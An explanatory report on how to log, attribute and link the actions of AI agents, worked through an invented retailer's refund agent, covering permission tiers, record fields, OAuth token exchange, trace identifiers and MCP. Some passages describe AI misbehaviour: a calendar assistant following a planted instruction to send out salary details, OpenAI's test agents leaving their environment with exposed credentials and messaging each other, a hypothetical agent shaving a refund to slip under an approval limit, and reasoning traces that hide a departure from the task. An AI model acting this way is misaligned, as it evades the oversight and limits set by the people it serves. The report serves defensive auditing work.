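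Authority also adds up across agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a hypothetical purchasing agent with broad access to finance, email and contracts. The company reviews the agent's permissions only when it is deployed, and over time other agents come to trust whatever it produces. Somebody who takes over one minor tool in its workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The logs look legitimate because every entry names a trusted agent. The actor field would be complete but would not identify the person behind the action, which is the failure that attribution completeness is meant to catch.

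### Ranking the gaps and setting tiers

The retailer's worst gap by number of calls is the billing database, followed by the document store, but a ranking by harm looks different. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and technology regulator, the IMDA, ties an agent's risk to the range of actions it can take, whether anyone can reverse them, and how freely the agent decides. It also distinguishes reading data from changing it, and a company's own systems from outside ones.

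On that basis the email gap comes first, since nobody can recall a customer's file once it has been emailed to a stranger. The payment account is next because it can send any amount, and the retailer gets money back only if the recipient or the bank cooperates. The billing gap is third. Each duplicate refund costs only the price of a lamp, but the gap affects 500 refunds a day. Unwanted replacement shipments come fourth, since they cost about as much each and happen only if the agent marks a note. Reads from the document store come last, provided the agent can't email what it reads.

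The retailer could then sort what its agent may do into three tiers and require more evidence at each.

| Tier | What it covers | Evidence required | People's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reading and drafting, where nothing changes and nothing leaves the company | Time, actor and arguments for every call | Review records afterwards |
| 2 | Changes the company can undo, or whose harm has a low fixed limit | All five fields and a full delegation chain for every call | Approve exceptions |
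| 3 | Actions nobody can reliably undo, and combinations that could disclose data or move large sums | As for tier 2, plus an approval that a system outside the agent's control recorded before the action | Approve each action |

The thresholds apply within each tier, so good records of 22 lookups cannot offset a poor record of one payment. Checking a particular rule may require fuller records than its tier does. For example, the retailer cannot check its ban on double refunds unless the billing log keeps results, even though billing queries are in tier 1.

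By this standard the refund agent is in tier 3, because it can read any customer's file and email any address, but its records fall short even of tier 1. The retailer can add evidence to the records or reduce the agent's authority. It could restrict emails to a fixed template and the address on the order, and refunds to $100 and the card that paid. It could also give the agent its own payment login without the right to cancel invoices, and stop it from marking notes "replace". Those changes would bring the agent down to tier 2. Most of them are settings that take effect the same day, whereas new log fields may need work from five owners. The retailer should test the records before moving the agent back up.

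Official advice differs on how much agents should be allowed to do. The six cyber agencies say organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out the refund agent. The IMDA accepts riskier uses if people approve significant steps, such as irreversible actions, and warns that people cannot continuously oversee every step at scale. Companies seem closer to the IMDA's view. The Cloud Security Alliance found in the survey Token Security commissioned that 53% let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had people review riskier actions, 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% gave agents full autonomy.

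The tiers above follow the IMDA's approach because a company can limit what a refund agent does, and a flat ban on sensitive tasks doesn't help a company that already has such an agent. The approvals in tier 3 are useful only while there are few of them. Someone who has to approve 500 refunds a day will soon stop reading the requests, a danger the IMDA discusses as automation bias.

### What surveys say about tracing and governance

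It is hard to establish how many companies have a gap like the retailer's. The most quoted figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), in which 28% of respondents said they could reliably trace an agent's actions to a person or system in all their environments. Another 46% could do so in some environments, 9% could not do so in any, and 16% were unsure. In the same survey, 21% said they kept a real-time register of their agents. The Cloud Security Alliance questioned 285 IT and security professionals online in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

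Deloitte reports that 21% of companies had a mature model for governing autonomous agents, based on a survey of 3,235 people, from directors to chief executives, in 24 countries in August and September 2025. Deloitte funded the survey and sells advice on the subject. The figure may be too high for companies in general, because every organisation surveyed already used AI daily and Deloitte describes them as "on the leading edge of AI". But only 23% were using agents at least moderately at the time, so some of the companies without mature governance may have had hardly any agents to govern.

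Both figures depend on respondents' unchecked beliefs about their own employers. A manager at the retailer who knew that four of its five systems keep logs might honestly answer that the company can trace its agent. Answers also vary with the question. In the Alliance's survey for Strata, 45% said they had end-to-end tracing of sessions, while 28% said they could trace actions everywhere. The share of organisations reporting an agent-related incident in the past year was 47% in its survey for Zenity and 65% in its survey for Token Security. Even in a random sample of 285 people, the 28% would have a margin of error of about five points either way, and people who choose to answer an online survey are not a random sample.

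The surveys suggest that in late 2025 many of the people responsible for security doubted that they could trace what their agents did. The 16% who were unsure may be the most informative group, because tracing agents is close to their job and they still didn't know whether their company could do it. The surveys don't measure how many companies could reconstruct a particular refund. They are also about a year old, and the use of agents has grown since.

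### A scan of six open-source projects

Nian and colleagues scanned code instead of asking people. They reported 617 security findings across six projects, including OpenHands and SWE-agent. The scanner rated 269 of them (44%) as critical. About 64% of the findings concerned tools that accept input from the model without checking it.

The count of 617 may include many false alarms. *Agent Audit* (Zhang, Nian and Zhao, 2026) describes the scanner, which reads code and settings without running the agent. In the paper's own test of 42 known weaknesses, it found 40 and raised six false alarms. It did much worse on OpenClaw, a large open-source assistant. Nian and colleagues report that it produced 680 findings there, of which they classed 615 (90.4%) as likely false alarms. Most of these concerned access that OpenClaw gives its extensions on purpose. The scan that produced the 617 used a different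 version of the tool on a different kind of software, so its false-alarm rate may differ. Only 134 of the 617 were in the scanner's highest confidence tier.

*AgentLens* (2026) reports 44 weaknesses in five popular agent applications, each confirmed by triggering it in a running program. That is about nine per application, compared with roughly a hundred per project in the six-project scan. The projects and methods differ, so the lower rate does not show that the scan's rate is too high, but a confirmed weakness is much stronger evidence than a suspicious line of code.

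Even if all 617 weaknesses were confirmed, they would be only indirect evidence about records. Nian and colleagues argue that security comes first, because a system that does not check what goes into its tools cannot produce trustworthy records of what they did. This argument works well for exposed credentials, because the actor field means little if anyone can act as the agent. It is weaker for unchecked tool inputs, the largest group of weaknesses, because a payment tool can accept a bad request and still log it exactly. An agent may also be secure but keep no log at all.

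A scan of the refund agent's code would also miss most of what the retailer's inventory contains. The invoice numbers are missing because of how the billing database is set up, and the payment login is shared because of a decision finance made years earlier. Predicting from code which records an agent will lack is an open problem, according to Nian and colleagues.

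## Choosing what to record for each action

The retailer can't tell from the refund agent's code which records it will lack, but it can work out which records it needs. It has to start from the questions somebody may later ask, such as whether the agent was allowed to send a refund, and then identify the fields that would answer them. If it starts from what is easy to save, the log may not answer any of those questions. The billing log, for example, has a time and a name but no invoice number.

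### From a rule to its fields

According to Zhao, people can check a claim about an agent only if it specifies the policy, the scope, the records that would settle it and who writes those records. "Our agent follows the refund rules" specifies none of these. "In October the agent sent no refund above $200 without prior approval by a person" specifies a policy and a scope, so the retailer can look for the records. The payment system records payments, but no system yet records approvals.

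The same exercise for five of the retailer's rules, all invented, gives this list:

| Rule | Fields needed | Fields on record now | Can anyone decide it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No refund above $1,000 | Amount | Amount | Yes |
| No refund above $200 without prior approval by a person | Amount, order, details of the approval, times of approval and payment | Amount, time of payment | Not for refunds above $200 |
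| No second refund for the same item | Item, result of the billing search | None | No |
| Write only to the address on the order | Order, recipient | None | No |
| Apply the refund policy in force that day | Version of the policy the agent read | None | No |

Nian and colleagues measure the share of a system's rules that an auditor can decide from the record. The retailer's auditor can decide only the $1,000 rule without qualification, so the retailer scores one out of five, or 20%. Like the coverage scores, this score is easy to inflate. If the retailer added a rule against refunds above $2,000 and another against refunds above $3,000, it would score three out of seven, or 43%, without changing its logs.

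The measure applies only to rules that a machine could check from fields. Nian and colleagues leave out rules that depend on judgement, such as a ban on disclosing information that could identify a customer, and list them as an open problem. The retailer can keep the photograph of a broken lamp so that a person can judge the damage later, but a machine can't determine from the recorded fields whether the customer dropped it.

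### One missing field

Nian and colleagues state that an auditor can decide a rule only if every field needed to decide it appears in at least one relevant entry, including entries for related steps such as approvals. In set notation, this condition is F ⊆ R, where F is the set of fields needed to decide the rule and R is the set of all fields in the relevant entries.

The argument holds for any number of entries. Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", and it follows almost directly from their definition of a decidable rule. The result matters because leaving out one field affects every rule that needs it.

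Capping the agent's refunds at $100 would avoid the question of approval. Suppose the retailer wants the agent to handle furniture as well, and adopts the $200 rule instead. The agent then refunds $340 for an armchair with a cracked leg. To decide whether it followed the rule, an auditor needs:

- the amount of the refund
- the order it belongs to
- the decision on the request for approval
- who made that decision, and that it was a person
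- the amount and the order that the person approved
- the times of the approval and the payment

The payment log records the amount and time of the payment but not the order number or any approval. The head of customer service may well have approved the refund in a chat message, yet the log entry would look the same if the agent had asked nobody.

For a rule with a threshold, the fields an auditor needs depend on the case. The amount alone shows that the $48 lamp needed no approval. Read literally, the proposition makes the rule undecidable for the lamp too, because its approval field is also missing. With only the payment log, an auditor can check every refund up to $200 but none above it, and the retailer wrote the rule for those larger refunds.

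A log that lacks a field on the list fails the test, but even a log with every field may not show whether a particular payment followed the rule unless its entries share an identifier. Suppose the payment and approval entries together hold every field, but only the payment entries hold an order number. If the agent pays two refunds of $340 on a day with one approval for $340, nobody can tell which refund the supervisor approved.

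### Seven fields and an example record

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a September 2026 review, proposes seven fields for each tool call. The table applies them to the armchair, assuming that the retailer has given the agent its own payment login and placed a rule-checking program in front of the payment system.

| Field | What it holds | Armchair refund |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The task the call serves | Case 7731, armchair delivered with a cracked leg; fingerprint of the customer's message |
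| Authorisation | Whose permission, its limits and its expiry | Head of customer service; up to $500, only to the card that paid; until 31 December |
| Inputs | The arguments, with sensitive parts masked | Refund R-5502: $340, order 58213, card ending 4410 |
| Outputs | What came back | Accepted |
| Delegation state | The chain at the moment of the call | Head of customer service → refund agent → payment system |
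| Policy decision | Outcome of the check, the rule and any approval | Allowed under the $200 rule, version 3; supervisor 2071 approved $340 on order 58213 at 10:31:12 |
| Links to earlier steps | What the call relied on | Billing query 9, no earlier refund found; refused attempt at 10:14:05 |
| Added here | Time, caller and software versions | 10:31:46; refund agent's own login; versions of the agent and its model |

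An auditor can now check whether the refund followed the $200 rule. The refund was above $200, and a supervisor approved the same amount on the same order 34 seconds before the payment, assuming the two systems' clocks agree.

The list adds the task, the policy decision and the links to the five items an investigator wanted for the lamp. The links would have helped most in that case, because they would have tied the payment to the billing query behind it. The review warns that links also take the most resources to store and search, and it mentions keeping full links for risky actions and summaries for the rest as one way to limit this. The retailer could link each payment to the query that looked for an earlier refund and leave the other calls unlinked.

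The authorisation field has to include a permission's limits as well as its owner. In the review's example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest flight to Tokyo, and a second agent charges $847 to the user's card. Although the amount looks reasonable, a reader can't judge the charge without knowing that the user's permission covered up to $1,500 for that destination and travel date. The review found no standard way to pass the user's permission through to the payment, so the agent's software would have to record it.

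Delegation state is nearly the same as authorisation when there is only one agent, but the two differ when an agent passes a task on or somebody later changes a permission. If the head of customer service leaves in November and her successor withdraws the agent's permission, the October entry still has to show the chain of delegation as it stood in October.

Proposals for such records use "intent" in different senses. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) uses it for the action the model proposed, and has a separate field for the action that actually ran. Both are worth keeping. If the model proposed a refund of $34 and the payment system received $340, the fault lies in the software between them, but a record of the payment alone would make the model appear to be at fault. *Agent Flight Recorder* also includes the versions of the agent's program and tools, which the seven fields leave out. Without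 the versions, the retailer could not tell whether a run of bad refunds began with an upgrade.

A record can refer to a customer's words without containing them. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) proposes logging identifiers and hashes instead of the user's text. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a text. Anyone who has the original message can check it against the hash, but the log doesn't reveal the cracked leg or the customer's complaints about the driver.

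Different readers also need different parts of the record. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) suggests showing users the consequential steps, auditors the policy versions and credential limits, and an affected person only the action that involved them. It also advises against using the word "verified" on its own. A record should identify who or what did the checking, the evidence used, and how independent the check was of the agent. An auditor could learn nothing from "Approval: verified" if the agent had written it.

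### Refused, retried and approved steps

If the retailer kept only successful payments, the armchair would leave one line. The whole sequence has five:

| Time | Step | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 10:14:05 | Agent requests a $340 refund | Refused, no approval |
| 10:14:06 | Agent asks for approval | Waiting |
| 10:31:12 | Supervisor reviews the request | Approved |
| 10:31:15 | Agent requests the refund again | Allowed, but the payment system does not reply |
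| 10:31:46 | Agent repeats the request with the same refund number | Allowed and paid |

Recording the repeated request matters if something goes wrong. Suppose the payment system had paid at 10:31:15 and only its reply went missing. If it failed to recognise the refund number and paid again, the customer would have $680. The retailer could see from the entry for the unanswered request that the second payment came from a lost message, and would repair the connection instead of the agent's instructions.

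Refusals are worth recording even when no harm follows. Suppose that after the refusal at 10:14 the agent had sent $199, which needs no approval. In a list of successful payments, this looks like an ordinary partial refund. It may be one, if the customer agreed to keep the chair, but the agent may also have lowered the amount to stay under the limit. If the refused request is on record, the retailer can see that it needs to ask which happened. The same is true of the email that an agent rewrote after a policy check stopped the first version.

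*Authorization Architectures* gives an example of recording refused actions. A user asks a calendar assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a planted instruction to send salary details to an outside address. The assistant tries to look up the salary and then send an email, but a policy check refuses both calls. A log of completed actions would show only that the assistant had read the calendar, which is harmless. The record of the refusals includes the rule that applied and the source that prompted the calls, so the user can see the attempt and either confirm the refusal or approve the action once.

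Approval decisions need the same treatment, including the requests a supervisor turned down. Without a record of refusals, the retailer couldn't tell a supervisor who reads each request from one who approves everything.

The timing of each entry also matters. *From Goals to Aspects, Revisited* (Yu, 2026) describes a design that writes an entry before each action, another after it, and one if the action fails. If the agent's program crashes halfway through a payment, the first entry still shows that the agent was attempting the payment, and someone can check in the payment system whether it went through.

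Nian and colleagues tested their own version of such a check, a program that sits between an agent and its tools and records allowed, blocked, waiting and approved calls as separate states. It added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call over 1,000 calls, or about a fifth of a second for the 24 calls in a refund. It also wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. At that rate the retailer would see 144 mistaken refusals a day if every call went through the check, but 12 if it covered just payments and emails. The test was small and nobody independent has repeated it, so the retailer would need to measure the delay and the error rate on its own calls.

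### Who has to build the fields and switch them on

Different parties have different logging duties because each controls a different part of the software. An agent's developer has to build logging that captures its inputs, tool calls, arguments, results and reasoning, including the plans it rejected, and has to give users a way to look up what the agent did for them. The company that deploys the agent has to set up that logging for its own work, protect the logs from alteration, and use them for monitoring and alerts. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the orchestration software, which assigns tasks to the agents, has to keep the records coherent across all of them.

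If the retailer buys its refund agent from a supplier and the product has no field for policy decisions, the retailer would have to ask the supplier to add one or build its own check. It is therefore better to compare the product with the seven fields before signing the contract. With a single agent, the retailer probably runs the orchestration itself. If it later connects that agent to a warehouse company's agent, the two companies have to agree which of them keeps the joint record.

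This division leaves out the owners of the systems that the agent calls, such as the billing database's administrator and the payment provider. Their systems record the entries that the agent cannot write, and the developer's logs can't make up for a missing one. The supervisor's approvals also belong in a system that the agent can't write to.

The law does not settle which fields to record. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. *Authorization Architectures* points out that the Act sets outcomes such as traceability and leaves the design to companies. The paper adds that only some agents would count as high-risk. An agent that handles refunds for lamps and armchairs probably would not qualify.

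### Whether to record the model's reasoning

Many models write out reasoning before they choose an action, but none of the seven fields holds it. The argument for keeping it is that access logs show what an agent did but not why. If the agent pays a refund to the wrong card, the log looks the same whether the model misread the order or followed an instruction hidden in a customer's message. Yu argues that a record should include the agent's reasons for acting, including its reasoning chain. Reasoning can also reveal a plan that left no tool call because the agent never carried it out. OpenAI estimated that monitoring such text would have given early warning of the Hugging Face breach, which is some evidence that it is useful.

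The main objection to recording an agent's written reasoning is that it may not describe what produced the action. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tested 16 models by deleting one step of their written reasoning at a time and checking whether the answer changed. For most models it rarely did, so the written steps mostly did not determine the answer. The steps mattered much more in some models trained to reason. With OpenAI's o4-mini, between 74% and 88% of the steps affected the answer on five of six tasks, though only 24% did on medical questions. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figure was 54% on mathematics problems.

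These results do not apply directly to a refund agent. Some of the tasks were as simple as deciding whether a text is positive or negative, which a model may do without reasoning. A reasoning step the model didn't need is also not necessarily false. Newer models have since replaced several of those tested. But the results differ so much between models and tasks that the retailer could not assume its own agent's reasoning was reliable.

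*Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examined a failure closer to the retailer's concern, in which a model departs from a source text it is supposed to follow. GPT-4o's reasoning mostly discussed the document's structure and never mentioned the departure. In 65% of Claude Sonnet's reasoning traces, the model argued that the source was misinformation and then gave an unfaithful answer. That reasoning would look responsible to someone monitoring the traces, who would need the original instruction to notice that the model had replaced its task with a different one.

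A refund agent could fail in the same way. Suppose the policy allows a refund for any lamp that arrives broken, but the agent refuses one because the customer has complained twice before. Its reasoning might read like sensible caution against fraud, and a reviewer would see the problem only by checking the policy. A company that keeps the reasoning without the instruction and the policy version may therefore be worse informed than one that keeps no reasoning.

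*Agent Flight Recorder* deliberately leaves out reasoning, partly for practical reasons. Reasoning varies between providers and model versions, takes up space, and raises privacy and intellectual property concerns, and a provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. If the refund agent wrote 200 words before each call, it would produce 2.4 million words a day, which would take one person about 167 hours to read. Some of those words would be guesses about customers, such as whether one of them is lying, and the retailer might have no good reason to keep them.

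The two sides mostly have different uses for an agent's reasoning in mind. Reasoning that is honest only some of the time can still help an investigator work out where to look, but it isn't reliable enough to settle a disputed refund. Anthropic's experience supports caution about relying on it, since one of the company's monitors classified an attack on a real system as a simulation because of its models' reasoning.

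The retailer could keep reasoning only for refused calls and actions in its highest tier, storing it separately from the main record and for a shorter time. For every refund, it could also record a short stated reason, such as "damaged on arrival, clause 4 of the policy", which anyone can check against the photograph and the policy. This check shows whether the refund was justified even if the model was responding to something else, and that is usually what the finance manager wants to know.

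### What each record can prove

| Record | What it can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own entry for a call | What the agent's software reported | That the call arrived, or that the list is complete |
| Entry in the system it called | That a request arrived from a certain login, and what the system did | Who was behind a shared login, or why |
| Result that came back | What information the agent received | That the model took it into account |
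| Policy decision | Which rule the check applied and what it concluded | That the rule was a sensible one |
| Approval in a separate system | That somebody with a named login approved these details at that time | That the person read them |
| Signed permission | That the holder of a key granted it | That the holder foresaw this action |
| Model's reasoning | What text the model wrote | That the text describes the cause of the action |

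According to *Authorization Architectures*, a digitally signed permission can show who delegated a task but not that the person intended the particular action that followed, and better cryptography won't change this. The review suggests asking a person to approve consequential actions. A supervisor's approval of the $340 armchair refund on order 58213 is much better evidence that someone intended that refund than the general permission to make refunds that the head of customer service gave the agent.

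In the lamp example, a complete log of the billing queries and their results would have shown whether the agent skipped the search for an earlier refund, searched too early, or ignored what it found, regardless of the reasons the model gave.

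## Linking records across systems, agents and companies

Even if each of the retailer's five systems logged every call in full, the finance manager would still have to pick one refund's 24 lines out of the day's 12,000 and put them in order. If the 500 requests arrive over eight hours, a new one starts about every 58 seconds. If each takes three minutes, the agent is usually working on three at once, and the manager can't tell from an entry's time which of the three it belongs to.

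### Why complete logs may not join up

Each system timestamps its entries using its own clock. In the armchair refund, the supervisor approved the request at 10:31:12 and the payment went through at 10:31:46. If the approval system's clock ran 40 seconds fast, its entry would read 10:31:52, and the agent would appear to have paid before getting permission. Setting all the clocks from one time source reduces the error, but a shared reference is a more reliable way to establish the order. If the approval system creates a random number when the supervisor approves, and the payment request contains that number, the approval must have come first.

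The same agent can also have several names. The customer records might list it as "refund-agent", billing as "RFND02" and the email system by its email address. A customer may be identified by an email address in one system, an account number in another and the last digits of a card in a third. Somebody has to keep a list of which names belong together and date every change to it, because an investigator in March will need the names that applied in October.

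Shared accounts cause the opposite problem, because one name covers several users. For example, the agent, the nightly billing program and the finance staff all use the retailer's payment login.

Handoffs add more parties. As *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* points out, the person who asked for the task, the agent that chose the action, the software that holds the credential and the service that receives the request may all be different. The review arranges authority in five layers: the person, the organisation that runs the agent, the main agent, any agents under it, and the tools. Authority can branch and merge between these layers, so delegation doesn't always follow a single line. If the refund agent asks a second agent to judge the damage in a customer's photograph, the document store's log identifies only the second agent and contains nothing that links its request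 to the refund.

The review also distinguishes the path of authority from the path of information. An agent can act on a note that another agent wrote days earlier, even if neither called the other. OpenAI's test agents did something like this when they left each other messages in the package service. A record of calls between agents would not link a message's writer to its reader, and the agents' shared login would not identify either one. To link them, the service would need to record which agent wrote each file and which agents read it.

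### A separate identity for each agent

The simplest remedy is to give each agent a login that no person or other program uses. The refund agent would then enter payments using only the rights the retailer had granted it, and finance could withdraw those rights without stopping the nightly billing program.

The retailer also has to decide what counts as one agent. If it runs ten copies of the refund agent at once under one login, the log identifies the type of agent but not the copy. That is enough for most questions about refunds, but not if only one copy has read a planted instruction, so each entry also needs a number for the copy or the task.

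A separate login identifies the agent but not the person who gave it permission. For a credential to identify both, the agent still needs its own identifier.

### Credentials that name the agent and the person

OAuth is a widely used standard that lets a person give one program limited access to another without handing over a password. A service called an authorization server issues the program an access token, a string that the program presents with its requests and that can expire. An extension called OAuth token exchange, which the Internet Engineering Task Force published in 2020, lets a program swap one token for another. With an agent, the exchange can work like this:

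1. The agent sends the authorization server a token that represents the person and a token that represents the agent, and names the system it wants to call.
2. The server checks whether the agent may act for that person in that system.
3. The server returns a new token that has the person as its subject and the agent in a separate "actor" field.
4. The agent presents the new token with its call, and the system can log both names.

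If the agent passes the task on, the second agent can make the same exchange. The resulting token lists the second agent as the current actor, with the first agent nested inside. Under the standard, the receiving system must decide on access from the subject and the current actor alone, and earlier actors are only informational. An investigator needs to know the earlier actors, so the log should keep the whole actor field.

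Token exchange also allows impersonation, in which the new token names only the person. The call still succeeds, but the system logs it as though the person had made it. A supplier that says its product "supports token exchange" may mean either version, so the retailer should ask to see the actor field in a real log entry.

The refund agent poses a further difficulty because the head of customer service is not signed in when it handles a case at 10:14. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design that could cover this. It uses one token to identify the user, a second to describe the agent, and a third in which the user grants that agent certain permissions, with limits and an expiry date. The head of customer service could sign such a grant once, for refunds of up to $500 to the card used for the purchase, and the authorization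 server could issue short-lived tokens under it for each case. The proposal builds on OAuth and OpenID Connect, a related standard for signing in, so a company could add it to its existing login services. The paper does not test the design in a working business.

Short-lived tokens improve the evidence as well as security. If each token covers one system and lasts ten minutes, a refund needs at least five, and the authorization server issues 2,500 a day. Each one can leave an entry recording the agent, the person, the case and the time in a log that the agent doesn't control. If somebody uses a permanent key in March, it may have leaked at any time since its creation, whereas a ten-minute token can be traced to one case. The issuing log can't show what the agent did with its access. A token for the document store shows that the agent had access to the refund policy that morning, but an investigator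 would need the store's own log to know whether the agent read it.

NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has raised the same issues in a concept paper for public comment, which imposes no duties. Booth and colleagues ask how to distinguish agents from human users, how to limit agents' rights with standards such as OAuth, and how to link an agent to the person it acts for. They also ask how to log an agent's actions in a way that others can verify and how to tie each action back to a person's authorisation. The NCCoE usually goes on to build example systems from commercial products, so its eventual guide may help companies that have to make older systems accept the new credentials.

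### One identifier carried through every call

W3C Trace Context is a web standard for a short string that a program adds to each request it sends. The example in the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) consists of, in order, a version number, a 32-character identifier for the whole trace, a 16-character identifier for the step that made the call, and a flag that shows whether the caller was recording the trace. Each system that receives the string keeps the trace identifier, creates a new identifier for its own step and sends both with any call it makes.

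If all five systems log the string, the manager can search for one identifier and get the 24 lines. The step identifiers show which call led to which, even if the systems' clocks differ. They would also link the photograph the second agent read to the refund agent's request.

A trace covers one task, but the retailer also needs to follow one lamp across several tasks. The lamp's earlier refund belonged to a different trace or to none, so the manager would find it by searching for the order number. Every payment entry should therefore include both the trace ID and the order number. The order number can be passed in the call's arguments or in "baggage", a companion standard for passing extra values from system to system. Baggage can reach every later system in the chain, including other companies' systems, so it is a bad place for a customer's name.

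OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that provides software for collecting traces and logs, and standard names for the data in them. Its naming conventions for AI systems cover items such as the agent, the model and the tool. In 2025 these conventions were still labelled as in development, so names could change between versions. By default, the conventions left out a tool's arguments and results because these can contain sensitive data. A company that adopts the conventions should record which version it uses and check that its records include tool arguments. It may also have to add its own field for the person whose permission a call relies on.

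Engineers built tracing to find faults, and many companies keep only a sample of traces to save money. A sample works for faults that recur, but if the retailer kept one trace in ten, it would have only a 10% chance of having the trace of the lamp refund. It should therefore keep every trace for tasks that move money.

The identifier is just text that the caller supplies, so a faulty agent can attach the wrong one, and it doesn't prove who sent it. It is useful for finding entries that belong together, but establishing who acted requires the token and the receiving system's own record.

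### The refund agent's 15 unattributed calls

The retailer's original logs leave 15 calls unattributed: the 10 billing queries, the 4 document reads and the payment. The table shows the remedies added one at a time.

| Remedy | 10 billing queries | 4 document reads | 1 payment | Calls attributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate login for the agent | No change, since the log already names the agent | No entry | Agent's own rights, but no person named | 9 of 24 |
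| Token naming agent and person, with both names logged | Repaired | No entry | Repaired | 20 of 24 |
| Document store logs its reads, with both names | Already repaired | Repaired | Already repaired | 24 of 24 |
| One identifier in every entry | Tied to the refund | Tied to the refund | Tied to the refund | 24 of 24 |

The second remedy fixes the records of 11 calls, but only if each system writes both names into its log. If the billing administrator upgrades the database to accept the new tokens but doesn't change the log format, the log entries for the ten queries will stay the same. An old database may not accept the tokens at all. The retailer could then put a small program in front of it that checks the token, logs both names and runs the query under the program's own login.

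The last remedy doesn't raise the score, but without it the manager can't tell which ten of the day's 5,000 billing lines concern the lamp, even though every line has the right two names on it. PwC's Acciarri and Sullivan recommend shared identifiers and central logging for the same reason. In their case of the unnamed technology company, recording a deal number in all four systems would have made it possible to compare each commission with the margin on the deal, though somebody would still have had to do so.

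Linking records doesn't add information that the records are missing, either. Even with all four remedies in place, the billing log still lacks the arguments and results of the ten queries.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The retailer could connect its agent to the five systems through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). A program called an MCP server would offer each system's functions as tools. The protocol's 28 July 2026 release covers access control in detail but leaves most record-keeping to whoever builds the servers and the agent.

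| Matter | Required | Recommended or optional | Left to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | If a server uses the protocol's scheme, a token with every web request, issued for that server | The scheme as a whole; short-lived tokens | How the authorization server works, including whom its tokens name |
| Caller's name | Nothing | The agent's software gives its name and version | Checking that the name is true |
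| Tracing | If a trace identifier is present, the W3C format | Sending one | Logging it and passing it on |
| Logging | No audit log | The previous release recommended that the agent's side log tool use | Fields, storage and protection |

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) excludes programs that run on the same machine as the agent from its access scheme and recommends that they take their credentials from the machine's own settings. A company that looks only at its web traffic can therefore miss these programs.

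Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids a server to pass on the token it received from the agent. If the server in front of the billing database needs to call another service, it has to get a separate token. This rule stops one stolen token from opening several systems. But it doesn't require the second token to name the refund agent or the head of customer service, so the next service's log may show only the server. Token exchange with nested actors is one way to keep the chain from person to agent to server.

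The July release also removed an identifier that some companies may have relied on. Earlier versions let a server give each connection a session number, which could be used to group its calls. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), the protocol no longer has sessions, and a server that needs to connect several calls has to create its own reference and have the agent send it back. Request numbers can't replace session numbers, because each one only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, and a client that loses a reply must repeat the call under a new number. In the armchair case, the requests at 10:31:15 and 10:31:46 would have different numbers, and only the refund number R-5502 would show that the second repeated the first.

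Another change makes independent records easier to produce. Every web request must now have the tool's name in its header, where a gateway between the agent and the servers can read it without opening the message. The retailer could log each tool name at such a gateway, which would record the document reads even if the document store logged nothing. To record which document the agent opened, the gateway would also need the arguments.

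The IAPP, an association for privacy professionals, published Duraphe's criticism of the protocol, *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents*, on 30 September 2026. Duraphe credits the release with better access control but argues that it lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging, which leaves companies with gaps in accountability and compliance. He praises a feature that lets a company's IT staff use their existing login service to decide centrally which agents may reach which systems.

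The praise is justified, but the central control is an extension and the access scheme beneath it is optional, so a product can support the protocol without having either.

The criticism goes slightly too far on tracing, because the release does fix the names and format of the trace identifiers. A Model Context Protocol proposal says this was necessary because some products already sent the identifiers, and traces would have broken if others had chosen different names. The post announcing the Model Context Protocol (2026) release candidate describes a single trace that runs from the application through the MCP server to whatever the server calls next. That happens only if every program along the way sends and records the identifier, and the protocol does not require them to. A company that buys two conforming products can still end up with two unconnected logs.

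Duraphe is right about logging. The release even marks the protocol's logging feature for removal, after at least twelve months, and directs developers to OpenTelemetry. Removing it loses little evidence, since the feature let servers send diagnostic messages to the agent's software and was never an audit trail. There is also a fair case for leaving audit records to a project that specialises in them. "Supports MCP" refers to a product's connections, so the retailer has to ask separately which fields the product logs and whether it forwards the trace identifier.

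### How two companies matched their records on 20 July

A manager can order all of a company's departments to use the same identifier, but nobody can order separate companies to do so. Companies also can't see each other's logs. When one company's agent misbehaves in another's systems, each company has a record of only its own side, either the calls sent or the calls received.

Hugging Face and OpenAI were first in contact on 17 July but did not connect their investigations. OpenAI did not yet suspect its own agents and asked only about damage to its data, so neither company had a reason to compare technical details.

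According to OpenAI, three details linked its investigation to Hugging Face's on 20 July. OpenAI's responders had traced the agents' activity to an account on an outside file-storage service and preserved the files they found there, which included Hugging Face credentials. OpenAI reported the credentials to Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of them in its own response to the intrusion. Hugging Face also said its investigation had found the same storage account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's package service.

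The three details differ in strength as evidence. The agents had used credentials exposed on the public internet, where a stranger could also have found them, so a matching credential is a reason to keep looking. At that point, OpenAI concluded only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The shared storage account narrowed the possibilities, and the hostname narrowed them most because it belonged to a service that OpenAI ran.

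None of the three was meant to link records. The match depended on OpenAI preserving the files before removing them, and on someone at each company reading out what they had. OpenAI's report does not give the date Hugging Face first found the hostname. If it was before the 17th, the companies could have connected their investigations three days earlier by exchanging hostnames during that first contact.

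A trace identifier would probably not have helped, because the caller's software has to attach it, and an agent that has left its intended environment may be using tools that don't. For such cases a company needs identifying marks that the agent doesn't control. It could send all its agents' outside traffic through a few known network addresses, or have a gateway sign each request with the company's name. Requests won't carry these marks if an agent finds another way out, so the marks supplement the credentials and hostnames that investigators matched in July.

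### Contracts and shared identifiers between companies

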